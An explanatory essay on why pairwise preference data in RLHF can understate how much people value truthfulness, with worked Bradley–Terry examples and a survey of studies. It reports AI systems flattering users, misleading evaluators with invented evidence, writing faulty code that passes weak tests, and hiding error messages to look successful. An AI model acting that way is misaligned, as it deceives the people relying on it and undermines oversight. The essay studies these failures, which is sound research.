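# Why pairwise preference comparisons hide what people value about truthfulness

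## Four ways to ask people what they want from an answer

AI companies use human judgements to shape how their assistants answer. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what people's judgements favour. The judgement is usually a pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Someone who cares a great deal about truth may still pick a false answer because they missed the error or liked something else about the answer more. The picks therefore may not measure how much people care about truth. Other ways of asking can give different results for the same two answers.

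Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, one with four times as many pixels as the common 4K kind, and asks a shop's AI assistant which of three sets to buy. None of the three is 8K, but the shopper cannot see the specifications. One possible answer is warm and encouraging, and recommends a set as 8K when it is not. The other is plain: none of these sets is 8K. (The example is an adaptation of one that Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, used in an experiment with shopping chatbots.)

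In a pairwise comparison, the shopper reads both answers and picks one. The developer stores the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but usually nothing about the reason. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, reprints one such record from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models. The question was who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources. The person picked the second answer, which was correct, but many people already know who the president is. The television shopper has a harder choice, because nothing on the screen shows which answer is right and only the warm one offers a television.

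An absolute rating asks the shopper to score a single answer on a fixed scale. Lambert (2026), a textbook also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a simple version that runs from 5, for an answer that is correct, clear and notably helpful, down to 1, for one that is incorrect or unhelpful. The warm answer deserves a 1 by the wording of that scale. A shopper who believes the warm answer will probably give it a 4 or a 5, and might give the plain answer a 3 because it is clear but leaves the shopper without a television.

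In a hindsight rating, people judge an answer after they have seen what came of relying on it. Here, that means asking the shopper a week later, when the set is on the wall and the picture has turned out to be 4K. The warm answer's rating now probably drops to a 1 or a 2. The plain one may keep its 3, or rise if the shopper found a real 8K set elsewhere.

Revealed behaviour is what people do, rather than what they say or how they score answers. The shopper might send the set back, complain, or stop using the assistant. Or they might keep using it but look up every specification first. A researcher can observe all of this without asking the shopper anything.

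### From choices to a trained model

Developers rely on comparisons for practical reasons. Lambert points out that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) adds that comparisons are simpler than absolute scores and that judges agree more when making them. In *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on pairs and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Some interfaces do let people say how much better one answer is. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale for this, but the training still used only which answer the person preferred.

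The process starts from a model that can already follow instructions. People compare pairs of its answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a reward model. This is a second model, which takes a question and an answer and returns one number, a prediction of how good people will think the answer is. The choices themselves contain no numbers, so the developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

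P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If the warm answer scores 1.5 and the plain one 0.5, the gap is 1. Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the formula gives 1/1.37, or 0.73, which predicts that 73 shoppers in 100 will pick the warm answer. Equal scores would give an even split, and a gap of 3 would give about 95 in 100. Only the gap matters, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction as 1.5 and 0.5. A score therefore has no fixed zero and can show only that an answer beats the alternatives, not that it is good. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer is often incorrect. Both answers in a pair may be wrong.

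Training uses the formula in reverse. The developer starts with people's choices and looks for scores that make those choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the choice the person made. If a shopper picks the warm answer, the penalty is 0.31 if the reward model scored that answer 1 point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 point below. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce these penalties. After many thousands of comparisons, the scores reflect the features that chosen answers tend to have, including accuracy only to the extent that it affected people's choices. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, used about 33,000 prompts at this stage.

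The assistant then answers a further set of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty, which keeps the assistant from drifting too far from the starting model. The penalty is a measure of the distance from that model multiplied by a number called β, so a larger β makes the penalty stronger.

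This step can magnify a preference. At the mathematical optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/β). Suppose the two television answers start out equally likely and the score gap is 1. With β at 0.5, the warm answer ends up about 7.4 times as likely as the plain one, or 88 per cent of the time if those are the only two options. With β at 0.1 it is about 22,000 times as likely. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, but the direction is clear enough: a preference that 73 per cent of shoppers share can become something the assistant does nearly every time. (Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the assistant on the pairs directly. They generally rest on the same formula.)

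In 2026, developers combine human comparisons with synthetic data and checkable rewards. The synthetic data includes AI judgements based on written specifications of good behaviour, and the checkable rewards are for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can test the result. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) says human feedback still has a central role, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its paid workers.

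### Truthfulness, accuracy and honesty

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguish truthfulness from honesty, which people treat as the same thing in everyday speech. A truthful system says only what is true, while an honest system says only what it believes. Checking truthfulness therefore means comparing a statement with the world, and checking honesty means comparing it with the speaker's belief.

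Accuracy is how well a particular answer matches the facts, so a truthful assistant is one whose answers are reliably accurate. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, uses "accuracy" slightly differently. It measures honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and accuracy by comparing its beliefs with the facts. For preference data, it makes more sense to apply the term to answers, because people see the answers.

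The warm answer to the shopper is inaccurate, but whether it is also dishonest depends on what the assistant believed. If the assistant misread a product page and mistook a 4K television for an 8K one, its answer was false but honest, which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) classes as incompetence. If it had the right specification and claimed 8K anyway, the answer was also dishonest. The shopper gets the same wrong television either way. The Consensus adds that honesty has no working definition when researchers have no insight into what a model takes to be true.

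Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness as a standard partly for this reason and partly because honesty leaves a loophole. A system that earns rewards for a falsehood could come to believe it, and would then pass every honesty check. Truthfulness and honesty also differ in current models. Anthropic found Claude Opus 5 more accurate overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but also found a surprising number of cases where it confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A shopper cannot see that the model was unsure. Human judgements can fairly directly reward only truthfulness, and only when people can tell what is true.

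### Why an accurate answer may lose

Suppose the shopper picks the warm answer. That choice could have three different explanations, so it doesn't by itself show that the shopper cares more about warmth than about truth.

The detection rate is the probability that an evaluator notices an error at the time of judging. It is close to zero for a shopper who cannot see the specifications, so we can learn almost nothing about what the shopper values from their choice.

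Perhaps the shopper did notice the error, or at least had doubts, and picked the warm answer anyway because it also compared prices and explained which set suits a bright room. The accuracy weight is how much a noticed error lowers an answer's value to the evaluator. In this case it was above zero, but the answer's other qualities outweighed the error.

The shopper may also not have minded. "8K" may have been a word from an advertisement, and any good large set would do. The accuracy weight is then roughly zero, at least for this fact. Something similar may happen with more serious matters. Sharma and colleagues studied conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In feedback submitted by users, they found that conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. The researchers suggest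 that this may point to a weakness in relying on short-term preferences, but that it could also reflect "a robust human desire to defer". We can't tell which from the thumbs-up alone, because a person who was misled and a person who was glad to hand over the decision could both give one.

These explanations call for different responses. Evaluators who missed the error need sources or more time. If they saw it but cared more about other things, a separate question about accuracy would at least show how much weight they gave it. But if they did not mind the error, the comparison measured their preference correctly, and calling the result a measurement failure would replace their values with the researcher's. There may still be good reasons to train assistants to be truthful, but they would have to come from something other than what this shopper wants.

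### Form and timing

People can compare two answers and say which is better, or rate how good a single answer is. They can do either before the consequences or after them, in hindsight, so there are four combinations.

| | Before the consequences | After the consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparison** | "Which of these two answers is better?" | "You now know that the set is 4K. Which of the two answers was better?" |
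| **Rating** | "How good is this answer, from 1 to 5?" | "You now know that the set is 4K. How good was this answer, from 1 to 5?" |

Ordinary RLHF data belong in the top left cell. Most preference datasets, as Sharma and colleagues note, capture short-term preferences.

A fair test varies either the form of the question or its timing, but not both. If a study set comparisons made in the shop against ratings collected a week after delivery, and the plain answer did better in the ratings, the improvement could be due to the form of the question or to the week shoppers spent with a television that didn't suit them. To test form, researchers could show shoppers the same answers at the same moment and have some compare them while others rate them. This is worth doing because behavioural economists have documented preference reversals, in which people's preferred option changes when only the method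 of asking changes. To test timing, researchers could ask the same question in the shop and again a week after delivery.

In this example, an answer's form might not lead people to prefer a false answer. Shown side by side, the two answers contradict each other about whether any of the sets is 8K, which could make a careful shopper suspicious. Someone who rates the warm answer alone doesn't see that contradiction.

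The question the evaluator faced is what counts, but the finished data doesn't always show it. Lambert describes how UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI judgements, turned scores into pairs by matching the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one. The result looks like a set of comparisons, but the judgements behind it were ratings.

Asking shoppers after the television is installed mixes two effects, because by then they have both learned about the error and bought the wrong set. Learning about the error raises the detection rate, while living with the wrong set may raise the accuracy weight. One could separate the effects by telling some shoppers about the error before they buy anything. If they then turn against the warm answer, they already cared about the error and only lacked the information. If only the people who bought the wrong television turn against it, that experience changed their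 preference.

Waiting also doesn't guarantee that people find out. Evans and colleagues argue that any standard that judges falsehoods by the damage they do would miss people who never realise they were deceived. A shopper who cannot tell 4K from 8K across the living room may still give the warm answer a 5 a year later.

Revealed behaviour is not in the table because it is not a reply to a question, so it can serve as a check on all four cells. If shoppers return many of the televisions they bought on the advice of answers that got top scores or won comparisons, those ratings left something out. But behaviour needs interpretation too. The plain answer sells nothing, so there is no television to return, and the relevant behaviour is whether the shopper comes back to the assistant. Some people will keep a disappointing television because repacking it is a nuisance. Lambert mentions a user closing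 the tab as a signal that developers may use, but a shopper who does that may have found what they needed or may have given up.

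## What a choice between two answers can and cannot reveal

People who miss an error and people who do not mind it can make the same choices. A small model with invented numbers shows how this happens and how far it can mislead a developer.

Suppose answer A is accurate and plain, while answer B is polished but contains an error. In the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores is the log-odds that people choose one over the other, which is the natural logarithm of the chance that they do divided by the chance that they don't. Style favours B by 0.8, so 69 per cent of evaluators would pick B if both answers were accurate. The error lowers B's score by 3 for evaluators who notice it (the accuracy weight), and one evaluator in five does (a detection rate of 0.2).

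For evaluators who notice, A leads by 3 − 0.8 = 2.2, and 90 per cent of them choose it. For the rest only style counts, so A trails by 0.8 and 31 per cent choose it. A's overall share is:

0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.31 = 0.43

The developer sees only the 43 per cent, which has log-odds of −0.29. If pairs without errors have already shown that style is worth 0.8 to B, the developer will conclude that accuracy is worth 0.8 − 0.29 = 0.51 to A, about a sixth of its true weight. Collecting more comparisons would only make the estimate settle more firmly around 0.5. The usual check of how well the reward model predicts new choices would not expose the problem either, because the model correctly predicts that 43 per cent of evaluators will choose A.

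### Missing an error or not minding it

Now take a different group of evaluators, who notice every error but barely mind it. Their detection rate is 1 and their accuracy weight is 0.51. A trails by 0.29 for all of them, and again 43 per cent choose it. Many other combinations give the same result:

| Detection rate | Accuracy weight | Share choosing A | Share choosing A if everyone noticed the error |
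|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 | 43% | 43% |
| 50% | 1.0 | 43% | 55% |
| 20% | 3.0 | 43% | 90% |
| 18% | 4.1 | 43% | 97% |

In this model, the choices do set a lower limit on how much people care about accuracy, which is the fitted weight of 0.5, but they set no upper limit. At least 17 per cent of evaluators must also have noticed the error, because with fewer, even an enormous weight would leave A short of 43 per cent.

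An analyst might try to separate the two groups by looking at pairs with different style gaps. If style favoured B by 3 instead of 0.8, A would win 14 per cent of the choices in the group that mostly misses errors and 8 per cent in the group that barely minds them, which in principle is enough to tell the groups apart. But this inference depends on people's choices following the Bradley–Terry curve exactly, and there is little reason to think they do.

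An experiment that varies the detection rate is more reliable. Researchers could mark the error and show a source for a random half of the evaluators. If A's share in that half is 90 per cent, the accuracy weight is 2.2 + 0.8 = 3, and the detection rate without the marking was (0.43 − 0.31) / (0.90 − 0.31) = 0.2. If A's share stays at 43 per cent, the evaluators were already seeing the error and gave it little weight.

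Economists have run an experiment of this kind on sales tax. Most American shops leave the tax off the shelf price and add it at the till. For three weeks, Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, attached extra tags to about 750 toiletries in a Californian supermarket, showing the price with the 7.375 per cent tax included. Sales of the tagged products fell by about 8 per cent compared with untagged products and with other stores. Based on shoppers' usual response to prices, a price rise as large as the tax would have cut sales by roughly 7 to 11 per cent. Most shoppers had therefore been overlooking the tax, even though it mattered to them once they saw it.

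They did know about the tax. When the researchers surveyed grocery shoppers, the median person knew the tax status of seven products out of eight. An evaluator may likewise know a fact and still fail to notice a sentence that contradicts it.

Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that hundreds of new tags could have put shoppers off for other reasons, so they also compared two kinds of tax on alcohol over three decades. A tax included in the posted price reduced beer consumption about ten times as much as a similar tax added at the till. Marking errors for evaluators has the same weakness as the tags. Evaluators may infer that the researcher cares about accuracy, which could raise the accuracy weight as well as the detection rate. Marking correct statements in some of the other pairs would help show how large that effect is.

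### Small gains and rare disasters

Comparisons can mislead even when evaluators notice everything, because a choice doesn't record how much better the chosen answer is. Suppose two assistants answer the same 100 questions, and people always pick the answer that is worth more to them. On 95 questions, assistant B's answer is better by 1 unit, perhaps because it is easier to read. On the other five, it is worse by 40 units because it gives the wrong dose of a medicine. B wins 95 per cent of the votes, but its answers are worth 105 units less than A's in total (95 − 200 = −105).

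A win rate for the whole model would be 95 per cent whether each of the five bad answers did 1 unit of harm or 4,000, so it cannot show how much those answers matter. A reward model takes the question as part of its input, so it can learn that people prefer A's answers about doses and B's answers about everything else. If training can then improve each kind of answer separately, the developer gets an assistant that is better than either A or B without needing to know how much the doses matter.

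How much better one answer is than another matters when no available model gives the better answer to every question. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no algorithm can always pick the best available model from win-or-lose data alone. Their proof uses two models that differ on only two questions, with each model better on one. One developer cares more about the first question and another cares more about the second. Both agree on which answer to each question is better, so they supply identical comparisons, and any algorithm must give them the same model, which will be the wrong one for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum also found that such trade-offs occur in practice. When they trained a model by direct preference optimization, its fit to people's choices improved overall but got worse on 27 per cent of the examples they tracked.

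The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a preference from how often people choose one answer over another. A gap of 40 units produces a far larger majority than a gap of 1, but barely a larger one than a gap of 10, which already produces near unanimity. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of an obvious spelling mistake and a piece of dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would reject both, so the model would treat correcting them as equally important. Preference datasets also usually contain only one comparison of any given pair, too few to estimate a frequency. A reward model can pool similar questions to make up for this, but pooling doesn't help where everyone agrees.

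Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgements, which took them about 6 to 10 per cent longer than picking the better answer. A model trained on the amounts produced the preferred answer about as often as one trained on the picks, 51.6 per cent of the time against 51.1. When the researchers weighted each case by what people would pay, the gap widened to 56.7 per cent against 52.8. The model trained on the amounts did worse on matters of style. The labellers didn't actually pay, so the amounts may be unreliable. The method also doesn't help labellers notice errors, and a labeller who misses an error will offer nothing to correct it.

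Public leaderboards are more exposed to this problem than reward models are. Chatbot Arena shows visitors answers from two anonymous models and ranks the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the visitors' choices. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average value such a ranking could lose. Suppose people choose an answer worth 1 to them over an answer worth 0 in 99.3 per cent of comparisons. By their formulas, the best model would in the worst case be worth between 2.5 and about 6.4 times as much to the average user as the top-ranked one. Real rankings may be much better.

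### Unnoticed errors as hidden context

People who supply comparisons differ in what they want and know, but the reward model gives each answer a single score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what that score represents. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgements but is missing from the reward model's input, such as an evaluator's income or mood. Whether the evaluator noticed an error also fits this definition.

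With enough data and every pair equally likely to be compared, a Bradley–Terry fit provably ranks answers by their Borda count. Under this voting rule, a candidate gets one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. For answers, this is equivalent to the average probability of being preferred to another answer in the pool.

Suppose a third answer, C, is accurate and fairly well written. Evaluators who notice B's error rank the answers C, A, B, and those who miss it rank them B, C, A. If 20 per cent of evaluators notice the error, B beats each of the other answers 80 per cent of the time, so its Borda count is 0.8. C always beats A but beats B only 20 per cent of the time, which averages to a count of 0.6. The reward model therefore gives B the highest score. B would score highest whether the evaluators who noticed the error thought it trivial or dangerous, because the count uses only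 their rankings.

If the detection rate rises to 0.4, B still beats each rival 60 per cent of the time, but C's count is now 0.7 and C ranks first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known defect of Borda counts, which can pass over an option that would beat every other option head to head. Here the defect happens to favour the true answer. Without A in the pool, C would lose to B, so the score of a false answer depends partly on which other answers the developer happened to include.

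Showing people more answers at once does not necessarily solve the problem. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of four answers, one from the older model GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. Even when a large majority preferred GPT-4's answers, the standard fit gave GPT-3.5's a higher score, because the majority split its votes. If 70 per cent of people prefer GPT-4 but divide their choices evenly among its three similar answers, each gets about 23 per cent, while GPT-3.5's answer gets 30 per cent.

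Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger of hidden context with a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This doesn't hurt the majority, but it seriously harms the students who need the grant. Averaging how much each answer is worth to people, instead of counting how many people prefer it, would account for the poorer students' greater need.

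Better averaging can correct for a minority with strong feelings, but it would not necessarily make an accurate answer win when most evaluators miss the other answer's error. Unlike the well-off students, who are right about what they need, these evaluators are mistaken about what they are getting. In the original contest between A and B, the average evaluator credits A with 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for accuracy and B with 0.8 for style, so B still wins by 0.2. If everyone had noticed the error, A would have won by 2.2.

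Siththaranjan and colleagues show that comparisons rank answers by their average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer. A person's passing mood might do roughly that. An unnoticed error does not, because it changes the value of only the false answer. For hidden context in general, they prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value, however many comparisons it uses.

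One proposal is to train the reward model to predict a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range would warn the developer that something is missing from the data. The method was tested on a set of comparisons in which some people had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the model was not told which was which. The answers themselves could explain 53 per cent of the variation in the mixed set, compared with 89 per cent for the helpfulness judgements alone and 77 per cent for the harmlessness judgements alone, so the method had detected the mixture. It might also flag an error that a sizeable minority of evaluators notices, but not one that nobody notices, because that produces no disagreement. When evaluators did disagree, the developer would still have to find out whether they differed in taste or in knowledge.

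*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot determine both the average and the spread of such a range. Both can be determined if the data also include absolute judgements, which show how often each answer meets two fixed standards of quality.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

The assistant often has information that the evaluator lacks. It may have read a dozen web pages or run commands, while the evaluator reads only a summary. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF teaches an assistant in this situation.

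Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators see some observations, such as a log file, and form a belief about what really happened. Evaluators use that belief to estimate how good each outcome was on average, then choose between two outcomes according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The evaluators' values are fixed, and their only limitation is that they cannot see everything. Lang and colleagues consider this optimistic, because real people are less consistent. The training algorithm treats the choices as if evaluators had seen everything, so the assistant learns to do what looks best to evaluators.

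Lang and colleagues prove that, when each outcome always produces the same observations, an assistant whose behaviour looks best to evaluators either behaves in the best way or shows at least one of two faults. In "deceptive inflation", it looks better than the ideal assistant would because it leads evaluators to overestimate its work by more. In "overjustification", it keeps evaluators from underestimating its work, but doing so makes the result worse overall.

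Both faults appear in their examples of an assistant that installs software. In one, the assistant can add a command that hides error messages. If evaluators tend to assume that a log without errors means nothing went wrong, training rewards the assistant for hiding its failures. In the other, a successful installation normally produces no message. If evaluators suspect that a missing message means the assistant skipped the job, it learns to produce a long log that they would rather not read. Making evaluators more suspicious would therefore fix the first fault but cause the second. Similarly, a trusting shopper rewards an assistant that confidently calls a 4K television 8K, while a very suspicious one may reward it for burying a correct answer under specifications.

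Developers could infer evaluators' values more accurately if they knew what evaluators believed. In the model with answers A and B, someone who knew that the detection rate was 0.2 could work back from the 43 per cent to the true accuracy weight of 3. Lang and colleagues prove more generally that a developer who knows the evaluators' beliefs exactly can recover the true value of every outcome from their comparisons, up to a constant, unless two sets of values would lead to identical choices. The constant does not affect which behaviour is best.

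That exception applies to the example with hidden errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant used the error-hiding command, so the choices show only the average value of the two cases. An algorithm could assign a very high value to one and a very low value to the other and still match every choice. In the example with the long log, the evaluators' choices contain enough information to recover their values. Lang and colleagues tried four versions of these tasks with simulated evaluators. Standard RLHF found the best behaviour in none of them, while a version that accounted for the evaluators' beliefs found it in three, once by luck.

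Nobody knows real evaluators' beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues show that a small enough mistake about these beliefs causes only a small mistake about values, provided that the choices could have revealed the values. How small the mistake about beliefs must be varies from case to case. In the model with A and B, a developer who took the detection rate to be 0.25 instead of 0.2 would calculate an accuracy weight of 2.1, and one who took it to be 0.18 would get 4.1. If the detection rate were zero, no calculation could recover the weight, because accuracy would not have affected anyone's choice.

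Developers also can't realistically describe a person's beliefs about everything an assistant might have done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling beliefs about a few features that people care about. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators approved of videos in which the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew that these evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball could attribute their approval to grasping and train the robot to do that. This works in general only if what evaluators believe they see varies enough to separate the features. If they believed every answer was accurate, their choices could not show how much they valued accuracy. The proposal is theoretical so far.

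### Answers that people can never check

Economists have long sorted goods by when a buyer can judge them. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, which a buyer can inspect before paying, and wine as an example of an experience good, which a buyer can judge once they drink it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them. Car repairs are a standard case, because the owner can tell that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey of the field, observes that customers still worry after paying that the work was unnecessary or never done.

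An assistant's answer can be a search good, an experience good or a credence good. Someone who asks for a shorter version of a paragraph can judge the result at once, so it is a search good. The claim that a television is 8K is an experience good, at least for a buyer with good eyesight, who can judge it after watching the television. Advice to take a vitamin to prevent colds is a credence good, because a person who stays healthy all winter will never know whether the vitamin helped. The category also depends on the person, since a mechanic can judge advice about brakes that most drivers have to take on trust.

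For the vitamin, asking for a judgement later may even lower the detection rate, because a healthy winter looks like evidence that the advice was good. To judge that answer, people would need information that their own experience cannot provide, such as clinical trial results.

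## What people reward when they compare two answers

In real comparison data, accuracy makes an answer more likely to win, but it seldom decides the result by itself. The choices alone rarely show why people preferred an answer, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers knew where the errors were.

### Accuracy among other qualities

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) investigated whether people's choices between answers encourage sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, they analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, including which answer was more truthful, friendlier or more in agreement with the user's beliefs. They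 then fitted a model similar to Bradley–Terry, in which each feature widens or narrows the gap between the two answers' scores. The model correctly predicted 71.3 per cent of a further set of choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

With everything else equal, even the strongest feature raised an answer's chance of winning only from 50 to about 56 per cent (0.24 in log-odds). Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest, although an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, so at least some of the crowdworkers noticed errors and minded them.

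That effect probably understates how much accuracy mattered. The list also included features for whether an answer was logically sound, rigorous and well supported, and some of the votes an answer won for being accurate may have been credited to those features instead. GPT-4 must also have mislabelled some answers, and we can't tell from the data what the crowdworkers had noticed. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that people's overall preference scores under-represent factuality, and the same uncertainty applies to that finding.

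Answers with invented facts lose votes when evaluators can see the source. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) studied 5,000 comparisons from OpenAI in which people chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. GPT-4 split each summary into single facts and checked them against the post. Whenever people preferred one summary to another, the researchers counted a win for each of its features over each of the other's, and they used these wins to rank the features. The highest-ranked features varied with the task and the type of text, but the lowest-ranked were mostly the same: too little text, too much content that missed the point, and made-up facts.

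Reddit posts are usually short, so the detection rate was probably high. The league method is crude, however, because when a summary with a made-up fact is also badly written, the effect of the bad writing is counted as an effect of the made-up fact. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) later analysed human judgements of Reddit summaries from the same OpenAI project. People gave most weight to whether a summary served the same purpose as the post and matched its level of formality, which suggests that other qualities compete with accuracy even when people can check it.

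### Errors that evaluators missed

Researchers can measure how often people catch errors by planting them in answers. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) had a model write two long factual answers to each question, then added one to three errors to one of them by hand. Three non-expert annotators compared each pair. They called 18 per cent of the pairs ties and picked the accurate answer in 77 per cent of the rest. Overall, 63 per cent of their judgements favoured the accurate answer and 19 per cent favoured the flawed one.

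Some of the 63 per cent were lucky guesses. If annotators who missed the errors were equally likely to pick either answer, the 19 per cent who chose the flawed one were matched by another 19 per cent who chose the accurate one by chance. Subtracting those guesses leaves 44 per cent of judgements that the errors decided. On that assumption, annotators noticed the errors in at least 44 per cent of judgements, and in more if some noticed an error but still preferred the flawed answer.

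The researchers also gave the pairs to AI judges. When GPT-4o was simply told to pick the better text, it chose the accurate answer 63 per cent of the time, or 81 per cent when it could check each fact by searching the web. A longer instruction, which told it to write its own answer first, raised its score to 78 per cent without web search, and searching added only 2 points. The human annotators did not get the same help, so we can't tell from this experiment how much it would have improved their accuracy.

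Sharma and colleagues ran an experiment with 266 common misconceptions, in which a user stated each misconception and asked for a comment. One answer corrected the user and explained why, while the other agreed convincingly. The researchers had a model write 4,096 versions of each agreeing answer and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. The crowdworkers did not hold these beliefs themselves, so they had no pride to protect. Their choices probably became less reliable because they could no longer tell which answer was true, not because they cared less about truth when the facts were more obscure.

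Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, came closer to measuring only how well people detect errors, because they asked people whether an answer was correct and paid more for correct verdicts. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 4,000 words and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the passage but had only three minutes, too little time to read all of it. In the other task, computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to run tests on a program and decide whether it worked. The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF, using 250 questions per task.

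RLHF barely improved the models' real correctness, but evaluators approved of their answers more often and made more mistakes:

| Task | Rise in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong answers that evaluators caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53% → 30% |
| Passages, with a reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59% → 35% |
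| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70% → 52% |

The evaluators' 58.5 per cent error rate on the passages, in the second row, is worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model, so they had not become lazier. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers contained fewer contradictions and more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read and tended to pass the few simple tests that the students wrote.

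Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll have since criticised the training method in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They report that the reward models for the passage task were never given the passage. The model being trained received only a fragment, which in about 87 per cent of cases contained too little information to answer the question. Training could therefore hardly teach it to answer correctly, and instead made its answers sound more convincing. When they supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, training raised its real accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance.

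Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the human evaluations, but their criticism makes it doubtful that ordinary RLHF would increase people's errors as much as the table suggests. The criticism matters less for the error rates before RLHF, when evaluators who were trying to be accurate, and were paid for accuracy, missed between 30 and 47 per cent of the wrong answers.

People do much better with enough time. The answer key for the passages came from three to five readers who worked without a time limit, so ordinary readers could find the right answers. But they answered the questions themselves and did not have to resist a model's argument for the wrong choice. Giving the same evaluators three minutes for some answers and an hour for others would show more clearly how much the extra time helps.

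Citations help people check an answer only if they open the cited pages. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes on assistants that search the web and cite pages. Voters favoured answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. In their Bradley–Terry fit, supporting citations raised an answer's score by 0.29 and irrelevant ones by 0.27. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

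Most voters probably never clicked the citations, and so did not notice when one was irrelevant. But the study did not track clicks, and some voters may have looked and not cared. An irrelevant citation is also a lesser fault than a false statement, because the sentence it is attached to may still be true. The researchers describe their results as correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in other ways.

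The same project also found some evidence that voters reward accuracy. The researchers entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in the ordinary Chatbot Arena with and without web search, hiding the citations so they couldn't influence votes. Overall, the two versions did about equally well, with 143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the version without it and 245 ties. On simple factual questions, voters significantly preferred the version with search. Accuracy is a natural explanation, but the researchers point out that answers based on web pages also tend to contain more dates, names and figures. Voters may have liked these details without checking whether they were correct.

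### Errors that other qualities outweighed

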